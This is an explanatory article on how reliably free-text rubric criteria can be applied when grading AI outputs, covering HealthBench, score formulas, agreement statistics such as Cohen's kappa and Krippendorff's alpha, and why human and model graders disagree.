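# How reliably free-text criteria can be applied when grading AI outputs

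## What a grading criterion is and who decides whether it is met

Rubric-based grading scores AI outputs on tasks that have no single right answer. An author writes short statements of what a good output contains and what it should avoid. A grader decides whether the output meets each statement, and the decisions add up to a score. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Developers of large language models adopted the method as their systems moved from tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic and code, to medical advice, research reports and other long pieces of writing.

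A program can compare the answer to a sum with the correct number or run code against tests, but neither method works for a message that explains a diagnosis to a worried parent. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two older ways to grade such answers. Developers can train a reward model, a network that outputs one number for quality, on people's choices between pairs of answers, or they can ask a language model for an overall judgment. In both cases the standard stays inside a model, where nobody can read it, and a low score doesn't show what went wrong. A written list of criteria lets people read the standard, dispute it and change it. Somebody still has to apply the criteria, and the survey distinguishes the standard from whoever does the judging.

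A criterion is a single stated requirement that an output either meets or does not meet. A rubric is the full set of criteria for a task, with the points each is worth. A grader is the person or language model that applies a criterion, and a language model in this role is called a judge model. A verdict is the grader's decision on one criterion for one output. Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct, usually because people decided them.

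Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent gradings of the same output agree. Validity is the extent to which the verdicts measure the quality the rubric's author meant to measure. A grader that marks every answer "met" is perfectly reliable but useless, because its verdicts don't distinguish answers that meet the criterion from answers that don't.

Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the judgement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which yield one judgement of the whole output, from analytic rubrics, which yield a separate score for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy or clarity. They place atomic rubrics at the fine end. An atomic criterion tests only one thing, so it can be answered with a single yes or no. "Mentions that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" is atomic, but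 "Is accurate and easy to follow" is not, because an answer can be accurate but hard to follow.

Researchers use these scores to compare models on benchmarks, and developers also use them to decide what a model learns from. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes an example from the development of a health model. The developers sampled several answers to each question, intending to keep the highest-scoring ones, but the best answer in a batch scored little better than the average. A later round of training raised the model's score on a set of clinicians' questions from 0.503 to 0.601, but on the subset where its answers had got worse, the score fell by 0.252, and the developers discarded the round.

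In reinforcement learning, the score is used as the reward, so training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses scores this way to train health models. One of its criteria requires an answer to recognise life-threatening conditions and to miss no diagnosis, assessment or complication. An answer that recognises the emergency but overlooks a complication gets a single yes-or-no verdict covering both.

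### From verdicts to a score

The usual rubric gives each criterion a number of points, positive for something a good output contains and negative for a fault. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write out the standard formula. Add up the points of every criterion that the grader marked "met", faults included, and divide by the total of the positive points alone:

score = Σ pᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ max(pᵢ, 0)

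Here pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the verdict is "met" and 0 if it is "not met". On a negative criterion, "met" means that the output contains the fault. An output scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative ones, and below 0 if it loses more points than it gains.

Take an invented case. A user aged 58 writes that they have had chest pain for half an hour, that their left arm now aches, and asks whether to take an antacid. The model replies: "This is probably indigestion, though pain that spreads to the arm can also come from the heart. Take an antacid and sit down. If it has not eased in an hour, go to an emergency department." The rubric has four criteria, and a grader returns these verdicts:

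| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriately recommends urgent care | +10 | met | +10 |
| States that the symptoms may come from the heart | +6 | met | +6 |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as sweating or breathlessness | +4 | not met | 0 |
| Recommends a medicine without asking what else the user takes | −4 | met | −4 |

The positive points total 20 and the answer has earned 12, so it scores 0.60. If a stricter grader objects to the hour's wait and marks the urgent-care criterion "not met", the same answer keeps only 2 points and scores 0.10. Flipping the verdict on the antacid instead would raise the original score to 0.80. In general, one flipped verdict changes the score by the size of that criterion's points divided by the positive total, so a doubtful verdict does more damage when its criterion carries more points and there are fewer other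 criteria.

Researchers normally calculate a benchmark result by averaging scores over conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, every conversation has equal weight however many criteria it has, and a single conversation's score can be negative. The flip from 0.60 to 0.10 lowers an average over 5,000 conversations by 0.0001, but if the score is used as the reward for that one answer in training, the reward falls by the full 0.50.

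Adding up points also lets a reply's strengths make up for its failings. If the reply had asked about sweating and left out the antacid, but had never mentioned urgent care, it would score 10 out of 20, a middling mark for advice that might leave someone at home with a heart attack. *ClinConsensus* (2026) contrasts this compensatory scoring with its own rule, under which an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least 10 of 30 criteria. That rule sets a minimum number of criteria but does not make any particular one compulsory.

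### One criterion in three forms

Dhole and colleagues give "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of a criterion that anyone can read but that a person or a model must interpret before applying it. The grader has to decide whether "if it has not eased in an hour, go to an emergency department" recommends urgent care or recommends waiting, and whether a same-day call to a family doctor would count. The criterion looks atomic but contains two questions, whether the answer recommends urgent care at all and whether that advice suits this patient.

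Whether an answer handles emergency referral "appropriately" depends on a judgement about the patient that the grader has to make before looking at the answer. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the 482 HealthBench conversations on emergency referral. In 453 of them, the physicians' majority pointed to exactly one category: 139 were emergencies, 180 were emergencies only under certain conditions, and 134 were not emergencies. The other 29 had no unique category. According to the paper, HealthBench accepts an answer in the conditional cases if it explains when to seek emergency care or asks for the crucial missing facts. For non-emergencies, You, Zhou and colleagues count an immediate referral as an error, so "go to the emergency department now" can be right or wrong depending on the patient.

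The same criterion can be written as code. Dhole and colleagues had language models translate rubrics into Python programs, and the one Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote includes an urgent-care check. If the check detects a warning sign in the user's question, it searches the answer for phrases such as "call 911", "urgent care" and "ambulance", and awards four points for a match. If there is no match, it deducts three points for a falsely reassuring phrase such as "just rest" or "don't worry". A simplified yes-or-no version would count the criterion as met if the question contains a warning sign and the answer contains one of the urgent-care phrases.

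The invented reply passes on every run because "chest pain" is among the warning signs and "emergency" is on the list. The grader has nothing to interpret, since someone did all the interpreting earlier when choosing the phrases. The hour's delay doesn't affect the result because nobody wrote a rule about delays. A plain phrase search would also pass "this is not an emergency". The phrases may also not work in other countries. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, classes the change from 911 to Japan's emergency number, 119, as a purely mechanical substitution, which it is for a translator. But one of the phrase lists in Claude's program has 911 and 999 and not 119, so "dial 119 now" would fail. The code is as reliable as a grader can be, but its validity depends on how well whoever wrote the list anticipated what people would write.

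A version that ties the verdict to evidence might read, "Quote the sentence that tells the user where to seek care and how soon. Met if this is at least as urgent as the guideline requires." Suppose the guideline, also invented, reads, "For chest pain that lasts more than 15 minutes and spreads to the arm, call an ambulance at once." The grader quotes the sentence about the emergency department, compares "in an hour" with "at once", and returns "not met". The grader still needs judgement to pick the right sentence, decide whether the guideline's entry fits this patient, and compare the two, but anyone who doubts the verdict can check it against the two sentences.

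On this one answer, then, the code gives a score of 0.60 and the guideline comparison 0.10, while the free-text wording allows either.

The evidence version needs a guideline that covers the point. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, the clinicians' sequel to HealthBench, against authoritative guidelines. For 881 criteria, a verbatim passage supported the requirement. For 67 the guideline contained nothing relevant, for 28 it contradicted the criterion, and for 9 it noted a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus. The remaining 150 concerned non-medical things such as formatting. The guidelines thus supported about 89 percent of the clinical criteria, or 86 percent after allowing for errors in the matching, which a language model did and people checked. Most clinical criteria could therefore take this form,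 but for the 28 that were contradicted, somebody would first have to decide whether to follow the physician or the guideline.

### HealthBench as the standard case

Much of the research on free-text criteria uses HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending where a model has to reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people try to make models fail, and selected them for difficulty. In *Dissecting HealthBench*, Liu and Liu (2025) found that 85 percent are in English and that they span 26 clinical specialties. A quarter are 18 words or fewer, so the model and the grader have little information about the patient. Liu and Liu also point out that most of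 the conversations are synthetic and may lack the odd phrasing and changes of subject found in real ones.

HealthBench's rubrics were written by 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. They contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, gives two examples: "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", worth 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose", worth −8. About 30 percent of the criteria applied in that paper described content to avoid. Each HealthBench conversation belongs to one of seven themes, including emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and seeking missing context.

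The benchmark's standard judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks each criterion separately as "met" or "not met", and the formula above turns these verdicts into a score. The judge does not have to cite a source. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark with rubrics drawn from guidelines, objects that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to medical evidence or explain why some criteria carry more weight than others. The guideline check in *Position* partly answers the first objection, at least for the later benchmark, because it found support for most of the clinical criteria there. It does not address the objection about weights.

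Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 of them, the consensus criteria, apply to many. OpenAI had physicians grade model answers against these 34, and most tests of graders on HealthBench use the resulting labels. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the set contains 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the 262 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation, for an average of roughly 870 cases per consensus criterion. The 34 criteria have only 30 distinct wordings. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77 percent of verdicts.

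These labels cover only the 34 recurring criteria. Researchers report that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians on these criteria about as well as physicians agree with each other, but that result does not directly extend to the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. In the median case, only two physicians gave a label. If they disagree, there is no majority, and a researcher who needs a reference label has to drop the case or settle it another way.

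HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, keeps the basic design but changes the material. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco's *MDIA* (2026), its 525 cases come from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and a model and cover care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI says physicians wrote the rubrics and then reviewed them in several stages, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

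The one new element in the scoring is an adjustment for answer length. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) explains in *InclusionMed* that the adjustment is used because length can influence automated grading. It is applied before the scores are averaged, and only the final mean is clipped to between 0 and 1. The group kept HealthBench Professional in its medical index but left out the original HealthBench because the eight models it tried scored too close together on it.

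The judge model is also newer. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells medical AI software, report that their own system scored 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, which is the model OpenAI uses, and 0.659 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

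## How agreement between graders is measured

Researchers can check a grader by running it again on the same output, by comparing its verdicts with another grader's, or by comparing them with reference labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used all three methods to test five judge models on a sample of the physician-labelled HealthBench cases. When they ran each judge three times, its verdict differed between two runs in 0 to 9 percent of comparisons, depending on the judge. Agreement among the five judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judges' majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority verdict, where 1 is a perfect match.

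Rerunning a grader measures how much its verdicts vary by chance, but not whether they are right, because a grader can repeat the same mistake every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change any HealthBench verdicts between runs. Yet in a preliminary check, it marked a criterion forbidding follow-up questions as "met" for a reply made up entirely of them, after correctly explaining that the reply failed the criterion.

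Agreement between graders shows whether they interpret a criterion the same way, but not whether they interpret it as its author intended. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite the clauses that the judges disagreed on most, alpha on a set of news summaries rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Low agreement is more informative, because if two graders return opposite verdicts on the same output, either one of them is wrong or the criterion allows both.

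Only comparison with reference labels gives direct evidence of validity, and that evidence is only as good as the labels. Han and Kim had to leave out the cases on which the physicians tied, which reduced 799 test cases to about 654. The omitted cases are presumably among the hardest to grade, so 0.681 may overstate how well the judges perform. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* describes a further problem with criteria that have several valid readings. If researchers make each rater choose one verdict and then merge the choices into a single label, they will count a judge as wrong for giving another defensible answer.

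### Two tables with the same raw agreement

Suppose two graders each return a verdict on the same N outputs. Let a be the number of outputs that both mark "met" and d the number that both mark "not met". Let b be the number that only the first grader marks "met", and c the number that only the second does. Raw agreement is the share of matching verdicts:

pₒ = (a + d) ÷ N

Some verdicts would match by luck. Two people who marked criteria "met" at the HealthBench physicians' rate of 77 percent, without reading anything, would agree 65 percent of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the first grader marks "met" in a share p₁ of verdicts and the second in a share p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

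pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance agreement that the graders achieved. It has no natural pass mark, so *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares judges with human raters, whose kappa averaged 0.801. The paper calls a judge human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of that average.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

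α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. In its nominal version, which treats verdicts as plain categories, Dₒ is the share of verdict pairs on the same output that differ, and Dₑ is the share that would differ if the pairs were drawn at random from all the verdicts. The ordinal version, for rating scales, gives small disagreements less weight than large ones. Alpha works for any number of graders and can be calculated even when some verdicts are missing.

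Two other statistics treat one grader as the reference. If that is the first grader,

balanced accuracy = ½ [a ÷ (a + b) + d ÷ (c + d)]

macro F1 = ½ [2a ÷ (2a + b + c) + 2d ÷ (2d + b + c)]

Balanced accuracy is the average of the grader's recall on "met" and "not met" cases. Recall is the share of the cases truly in a class that the grader labels correctly. Precision is the share of the grader's verdicts for a class that are correct. The F1 score for a class combines its precision and recall.

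Here are two invented sets of 100 paired verdicts. The graders match on 90 outputs in each.

| | Mostly "met" | Evenly divided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both "met" (a) | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first "met" (b) | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second "met" (c) | 5 | 5 |
| Both "not met" (d) | 5 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
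| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Macro F1 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

In the first set, each grader marks 90 of the 100 outputs "met", so they would agree by chance at a rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their actual agreement is 0.90, which is 0.08 above chance out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. In the second set, actual agreement is also 0.90, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The difference matters because the graders agree much less about failures in the first set. At least one grader found a failure in 15 outputs there, and both did in only 5 of them, compared with 45 of 55 in the second set.

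Published results show the same effect. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human ones on 664 criteria and found 89.3 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.76. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three judges labelled 10,992 items for whether an AI agent had asserted an error. Pairs of judges agreed on more than 95 percent of the items, but their kappas, from 0.748 to 0.785, were similar to the first study's. The kappa formula implies that the agreement expected by chance was about 0.55 in the first study and 0.81 in the second, so the extra six points of raw agreement came from the second study's more lopsided labels.

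### Whether kappa is too harsh

When nearly all verdicts are the same, the agreement expected by chance approaches 1, leaving little room above it, so a few split verdicts can bring kappa close to zero. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this "kappa paradox" in 1990, and people still argue about whether it is a flaw in kappa.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that a statistic used to choose a judge model should not change with the mix of labels, as kappa does. For example, a judge that labels 90 percent of "met" cases and 90 percent of "not met" cases correctly has a kappa of 0.80 on 50 cases of each, but 0.59 on 90 "met" and 10 "not met" cases. Macro F1 also falls, from 0.90 to 0.79, while balanced accuracy remains 0.90.

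Another argument for balanced accuracy applies when a researcher wants to know which of two models misbehaves more often. If a judge catches a share s of the bad responses and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the gap it reports between the models is the true gap multiplied by s − f. This multiplier, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves more of the gap than the others.

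The choice of statistic can change which judge scores higher. In one of the paper's examples, 83 of 1,000 responses violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 76 percent of the violations and clears 85 percent of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57 percent and clears 92 percent. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, but Judge B has the higher macro F1, plain accuracy and kappa. The kappa values, calculated here from the paper's counts, are 0.42 for B and 0.38 for A. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for macro F1 and 67.5 percent for accuracy. The simulation did not include kappa.

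This is a good argument for using balanced accuracy to compare models, but a weaker one for other uses. Judge A flags 196 responses when only 83 are violations, and two out of three of its flags are wrong, which would matter a lot to a developer using each verdict as a reward. Collot and colleagues also say that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known, but for free-text criteria the "truth" is often the verdict of a couple of physicians who might have disagreed.

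*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) defends chance correction. It found judges whose verdicts overlapped heavily but whose chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative. They would have seemed consistent from the overlap alone. A grader that marks everything "met" would match 90 percent of the labels in the mostly "met" table, but its kappa would be 0.

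The low kappa in that table is justified because the second grader passed half of the outputs that the first grader failed, which also lowers balanced accuracy to 0.72. Kappa is unduly low for the 90-percent judge, at 0.59. Distinguishing the two cases requires the four counts, and even those are unreliable with only ten failures in the sample.

### Statistics that coincide

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that five common statistics are equal for yes-or-no verdicts: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's correlation, for instance, is Pearson's calculated on ranks, and ranking two possible verdicts only relabels 0 and 1, which leaves Pearson's correlation unchanged. Reporting several of these statistics therefore adds no evidence beyond the first. Kappa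 does add information, because it equals phi when both graders mark "met" equally often and is closer to zero otherwise. A gap between kappa and phi therefore shows that one grader is more lenient.

They prove a similar result for panels. Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to any number of graders by pooling their verdicts to work out expected agreement. For R graders who each judge the same N items with yes or no,

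α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) ÷ (NR)

where κ_F is Fleiss' kappa. With more than a few hundred verdicts, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are practically the same.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, train a small medical model with rubric scores as the reward. To test possible judges, they had six models grade one reply to each of 200 cases, which produced about 14,500 verdicts. The two agreement figures they report are strangely far apart, with an alpha of 0.999 and a mean kappa between pairs of judges of 0.439. They attribute the difference to heavily imbalanced verdicts and call kappa the more conservative measure.

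The formulas rule this explanation out because nominal alpha corrects for chance just as kappa does, so imbalance lowers both. In the mostly "met" table, for example, alpha is 0.45 and kappa is 0.44. With 14,500 verdicts and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.439, alpha would be about 0.00004 higher. Fleiss' kappa can differ from the average of the pairwise kappas if some judges are more lenient than others, but pooling those judges' verdicts raises expected agreement, which lowers both Fleiss' kappa and alpha.

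Counting disagreements leads to the same conclusion. An alpha of 0.999 means that observed disagreement is a thousandth of the disagreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, expected disagreement can't be much above one half, so at most about one pair of verdicts in 2,000 could differ. Six judges form 15 pairs on each of roughly 2,400 criteria, or about 36,000 pairs in total, so about 18 could differ. A single dissenter among six judges creates five differing pairs, so the panel would have to be unanimous on all but three or four criteria. The pairwise kappas would then also average about 0.999, but Wang and colleagues report kappas with GPT-4.1 from 0.235 for the weakest judge to 0.653 for the best.

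Results from other panels match the formulas. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, about nine in ten labels were the same, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.763, well inside the range of the pairwise kappas. *RECOM* (2026) used rating scales, to which the identity doesn't strictly apply, but its three-judge alphas of 0.898 and 0.853 were close to the pairwise figures.

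The ORBIT verdicts may not have been very lopsided. On 60 of the 200 cases, one judge agreed with a physician's verdicts 79.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.578. These figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 52 percent, so "met" and "not met" verdicts were nearly balanced. Wang and colleagues chose those cases because the judges disagreed about them, so the other 140 may be less balanced. But no degree of imbalance would produce both 0.999 and 0.439. A calculation error, or an alpha computed on different data, is a more likely explanation, and 0.439 is the figure to use.

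### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on judge models and found that few stated the choices behind their agreement figures. Their checklist asks researchers to:

- name the kind of verdict: yes or no, a preference between two outputs, a rating, or a set of categories that includes "cannot assess"
- say how they handled ties and "cannot assess" verdicts, and what share of cases received a usable verdict
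- print the four counts for judge and reference, which show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient
- give one correlation for yes-or-no verdicts, not several
- state how far "cannot assess" counts as differing from "met" and from "not met", if it stays as a third verdict
- say whether they pooled all verdicts, averaged over criteria, or first reduced each output to one result
- for a panel, give one measure of agreement between judges, plus each judge's own table of counts.

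Measured agreement depends on how "cannot assess" judgements are handled. In a worked example with 100 judgements, Rao and Callison-Burch get a kappa of 0.416 if they drop these cases, 0.394 if they count them as "not met" and 0.370 if they keep them as a third category.

Pooling can have a much larger effect. They imagine a rubric with one easy criterion, met 80 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.9, and one hard criterion, met 5 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.2. The average kappa is 0.55. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, though it is 0.89 if both criteria have the same number of verdicts. Pooling raises the figure because both graders usually mark the first criterion as met and the second as not met, and the pooled kappa counts this as agreement. A high pooled kappa can therefore hide a criterion that the graders can hardly apply.

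*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, explains briefly but adequately how it measures agreement. Its judges choose among three verdicts. The paper counts "satisfied" as covered and the other two as uncovered, then calculates macro F1 for each report and averages the scores over 12 reports.

Verdicts on the same answer are not independent, because a judge that misreads the answer may get several criteria wrong at once. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend estimating the margin of error by resampling whole answers, because resampling individual verdicts makes the result look more precise than it is.

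The margin matters when a study has few verdicts or compares similar judges. When the difference is large, the choice of statistic matters more. In *Autorubric*, another paper by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), two judge models graded the reports of AI research systems against 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5 percent of verdicts, but the pooled kappa was only 0.53.

### Dividing up the variance

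Kappa and alpha measure how much graders disagree but don't identify the sources of the disagreement. Another family of methods splits the variance of the scores or verdicts by source.

The simplest member is the intraclass correlation, which researchers usually apply to total scores. Suppose several judges score the same replies. The scores vary because some replies are better than others (σ²_reply), because some judges are stricter than others (σ²_judge), and for reasons that neither of these covers (σ²_rest). The intraclass correlation for one judge is the share due to the replies:

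ICC(A,1) = σ²_reply ÷ (σ²_reply + σ²_judge + σ²_rest)

For the average of k judges, the unwanted parts shrink:

ICC(A,k) = σ²_reply ÷ (σ²_reply + (σ²_judge + σ²_rest) ÷ k)

The A stands for absolute agreement, meaning that differences in strictness between judges lower the coefficient. An ordinary correlation ignores these differences, so a judge can correlate well with people while grading far more harshly throughout, as *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out. *BenGER* uses the intraclass correlation to measure how reliable a single human reviewer is and how reliable the reviewers' average is. A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without those figures.

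Wang and colleagues report a reliability of 0.881 for their panel of six judges and 0.553 for a single judge, and their appendix relies mainly on the panel figure. The panel figure can be calculated from the single-judge one. At 0.553, the unwanted variance is 0.81 times the variance between replies. Averaging six judges divides that ratio by six, to 0.135, and 1 ÷ 1.135 is 0.881. The panel's average is quite dependable, but their training runs use one judge at a time, so 0.553 is the relevant figure for those runs.

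Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the method to more sources. For rubric verdicts, with "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, a suitable model is

σ²_total = σ²_grader + σ²_criterion + σ²_case + σ²_remainder

The grader part is large if some graders mark "met" more readily than others, and the criterion part is large if some criteria are easier to meet. The case part reflects differences between answers that clearly meet a criterion and those that clearly don't. The remainder covers disagreements between graders on the same case for reasons other than general strictness.

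The two invented tables show why the case part is needed. If we treat each table as a single criterion, there is no criterion part, and because the graders are equally strict, there is no grader part either. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "met" verdicts, so it is 0.09 for the mostly "met" table and 0.25 for the evenly divided one. The case part is the covariance between the two graders' verdicts, which equals the share of outputs that both mark "met" minus the share expected by chance. That is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04 in the first table and 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 in the second. The remainder is 0.05 in both tables because each has ten split verdicts.

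The case part is 44 percent of the total in the first table and 80 percent in the second, which match the two kappas. The graders disagree equally often in both tables, but the first has far fewer real differences between answers, so disagreement makes up a larger share of its total.

If the model has no part for the case, all of the variance goes into the remainder, including the differences between answers. The remainder would then be 100 percent in both tables, although the graders agreed on 90 of the 100 outputs, so calling it noise would be a serious mistake. The model that Borgohain and Mariathas fit to the HealthBench labels has parts for physician and criterion but none for the case, so its large remainder mixes disagreement with differences between cases that the physicians agreed about.

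The variation that remains after accounting for differences between cases can include both differences in interpretation and inconsistency. One grader may consistently accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as a referral while another consistently rejects it, and a third may change its verdict from one run to the next. To separate these, researchers need each grader to judge the same case more than once, because differences in interpretation persist across reruns.

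Han and Kim's figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement among judge models is consistent rather than random. If their judges marked "met" about as often as the physicians did, an alpha of 0.375 means that two judges disagreed on about 22 percent of cases, whereas even the least stable judge contradicted itself on only 9 percent. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between judges, so averaging several runs of the same judge would have removed little of it.

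## Why graders apply the same criterion differently

When two graders differ consistently, it is usually because the criterion leaves a question open and they have answered it differently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders across 14 studies. On texts that divided the human coders, the models agreed much less with people and disagreed more with each other. This suggests that disagreement often comes from the text or the instructions rather than the quirks of one model.

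### Questions the wording leaves open

Evaluative words are the most familiar cause. Suppose a criterion reads "responds with empathy" and the reply opens with "Sorry to hear that" before listing drug doses. One grader accepts the phrase, and another expects the reply to address the user's worry. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous words, which have several meanings, from vague words, which have a clear meaning but no sharp boundary. A definition can settle which meaning the criterion's author intended, but graders must still decide whether a borderline answer qualifies.

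Such criteria are also harder for judge models. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch sorted criteria by keyword and counted how often their two judges disagreed. The judges disagreed on 27.9 percent of criteria that call for critical analysis, such as weighing a method's strengths and limitations, compared with 21.5 percent overall. The rate was 14 to 15 percent for criteria with keywords about enumeration or depth. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) argues that a task often feels subjective only because its instructions leave annotators to guess the designer's intent. One of its most disputed criteria is "Mandatory Requirement". In an invented example, "staff should report incidents" is mandatory if "should" is an order and optional if it is advice. If the instructions don't specify which reading to use, annotators have to choose one themselves.

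Many criteria also don't specify how much is enough. If a criterion reads "lists the drug's common side effects" and the answer gives three out of five, graders have to choose their own threshold. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models clarify vague requests in computational science, had this problem with a half-credit score for partly recovering what the user wanted. Where an annotator's scores on five trial cases differed from the expected scores, the benchmark's developers tightened the wording and kept the expected scores. The annotator still flagged five of the 80 main cases as ambiguous under the rubric. Putting a number in the criterion may not solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges disagreed on 11 of 30 verdicts about quantitative thresholds, the highest rate of any type, though 30 verdicts is a small sample.

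Graders can also disagree because a criterion lacks a date and a named source, which it needs when the correct answer changes over time. For example, a criterion might require "the most up-to-date advice" on a screening test, and a health agency might lower the starting age for that test from 50 to 45 in March. A grader in June could fail a February answer that says 50 because it is out of date, or pass it because it was right when written. A judge model whose training data end in January might fail a later answer that correctly says 45.

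When a criterion contains two conditions, graders have to decide whether an answer that meets only one should pass. An answer that explains the risks but doesn't mention a pharmacist fails "Explains the risks and suggests asking a pharmacist" on a strict reading, but a grader who thinks the risks are the point may pass it. HealthBench's consensus criteria are often compound. Borgohain and Mariathas count 74 component criteria in the 30 distinct wordings of those criteria. Annotators can also differ when one passage bears on several criteria but they can choose only one label. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, 64.7 percent of the text units that bore on any criterion bore on at least two.

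Some criteria depend on a condition that the output doesn't meet. "If the answer recommends a medicine, it states the dose" doesn't specify how to grade an answer that recommends no medicine. One grader marks the criterion "met" because the answer broke no rule, another marks it "not met" because there is no dose, and a third says it cannot be assessed.

### Conventions that raters know and the text omits

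Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a real example of an untriggered condition. They compared five automated judges with human labels on 5,003 output-criterion pairs from seven public benchmarks. Three were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Every judge received the same criterion texts, without examples.

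One criterion, for chatbot replies that were supposed to use a supplied fact, required that the reply "uses that fact well". For 18 replies, no fact had been supplied. The human raters marked all 18 "met", 17 of them unanimously, while Jev marked 16 "not met". The explanation that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave for one such verdict was that the reply could not use a fact that nobody had provided. Both readings are defensible, but the raters shared a convention that the criterion did not state. The 18 replies came from only three conversations, so they show that the problem exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

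The largest gap appeared on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which trained raters had scored on five levels. Level 3 on the grammar scale is "Some errors in grammar and usage", and level 5 in the criterion is "native-like facility". Jev and the three language models matched the raters' grammar level on 0.4 to 19.0 percent of essays, whereas one rater matched the other on 50.4 percent. On average, these judges scored essays one to two levels lower than the raters did. The raters had probably learned in training how many errors count as "some" for a teenager who is still learning English.

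Two further results support this explanation. First, Jev could tell better essays from worse ones. Averaged over six traits, its ranking correlated with the raters' mean about as well as one rater's ranking did with the other's (0.481 against 0.483). The main error Jev and the language models made was in where they placed the levels, since adding one level to every rating they gave raised their share of exact matches from 13 to 30 percent to 47 to 60 percent, compared with 51 percent between raters. Second, they did much better on cohesion, where the scale lists features a reader can look for, such as transitional words. They matched the cohesion label on 36 to 45 percent of essays, against 45 percent between raters.

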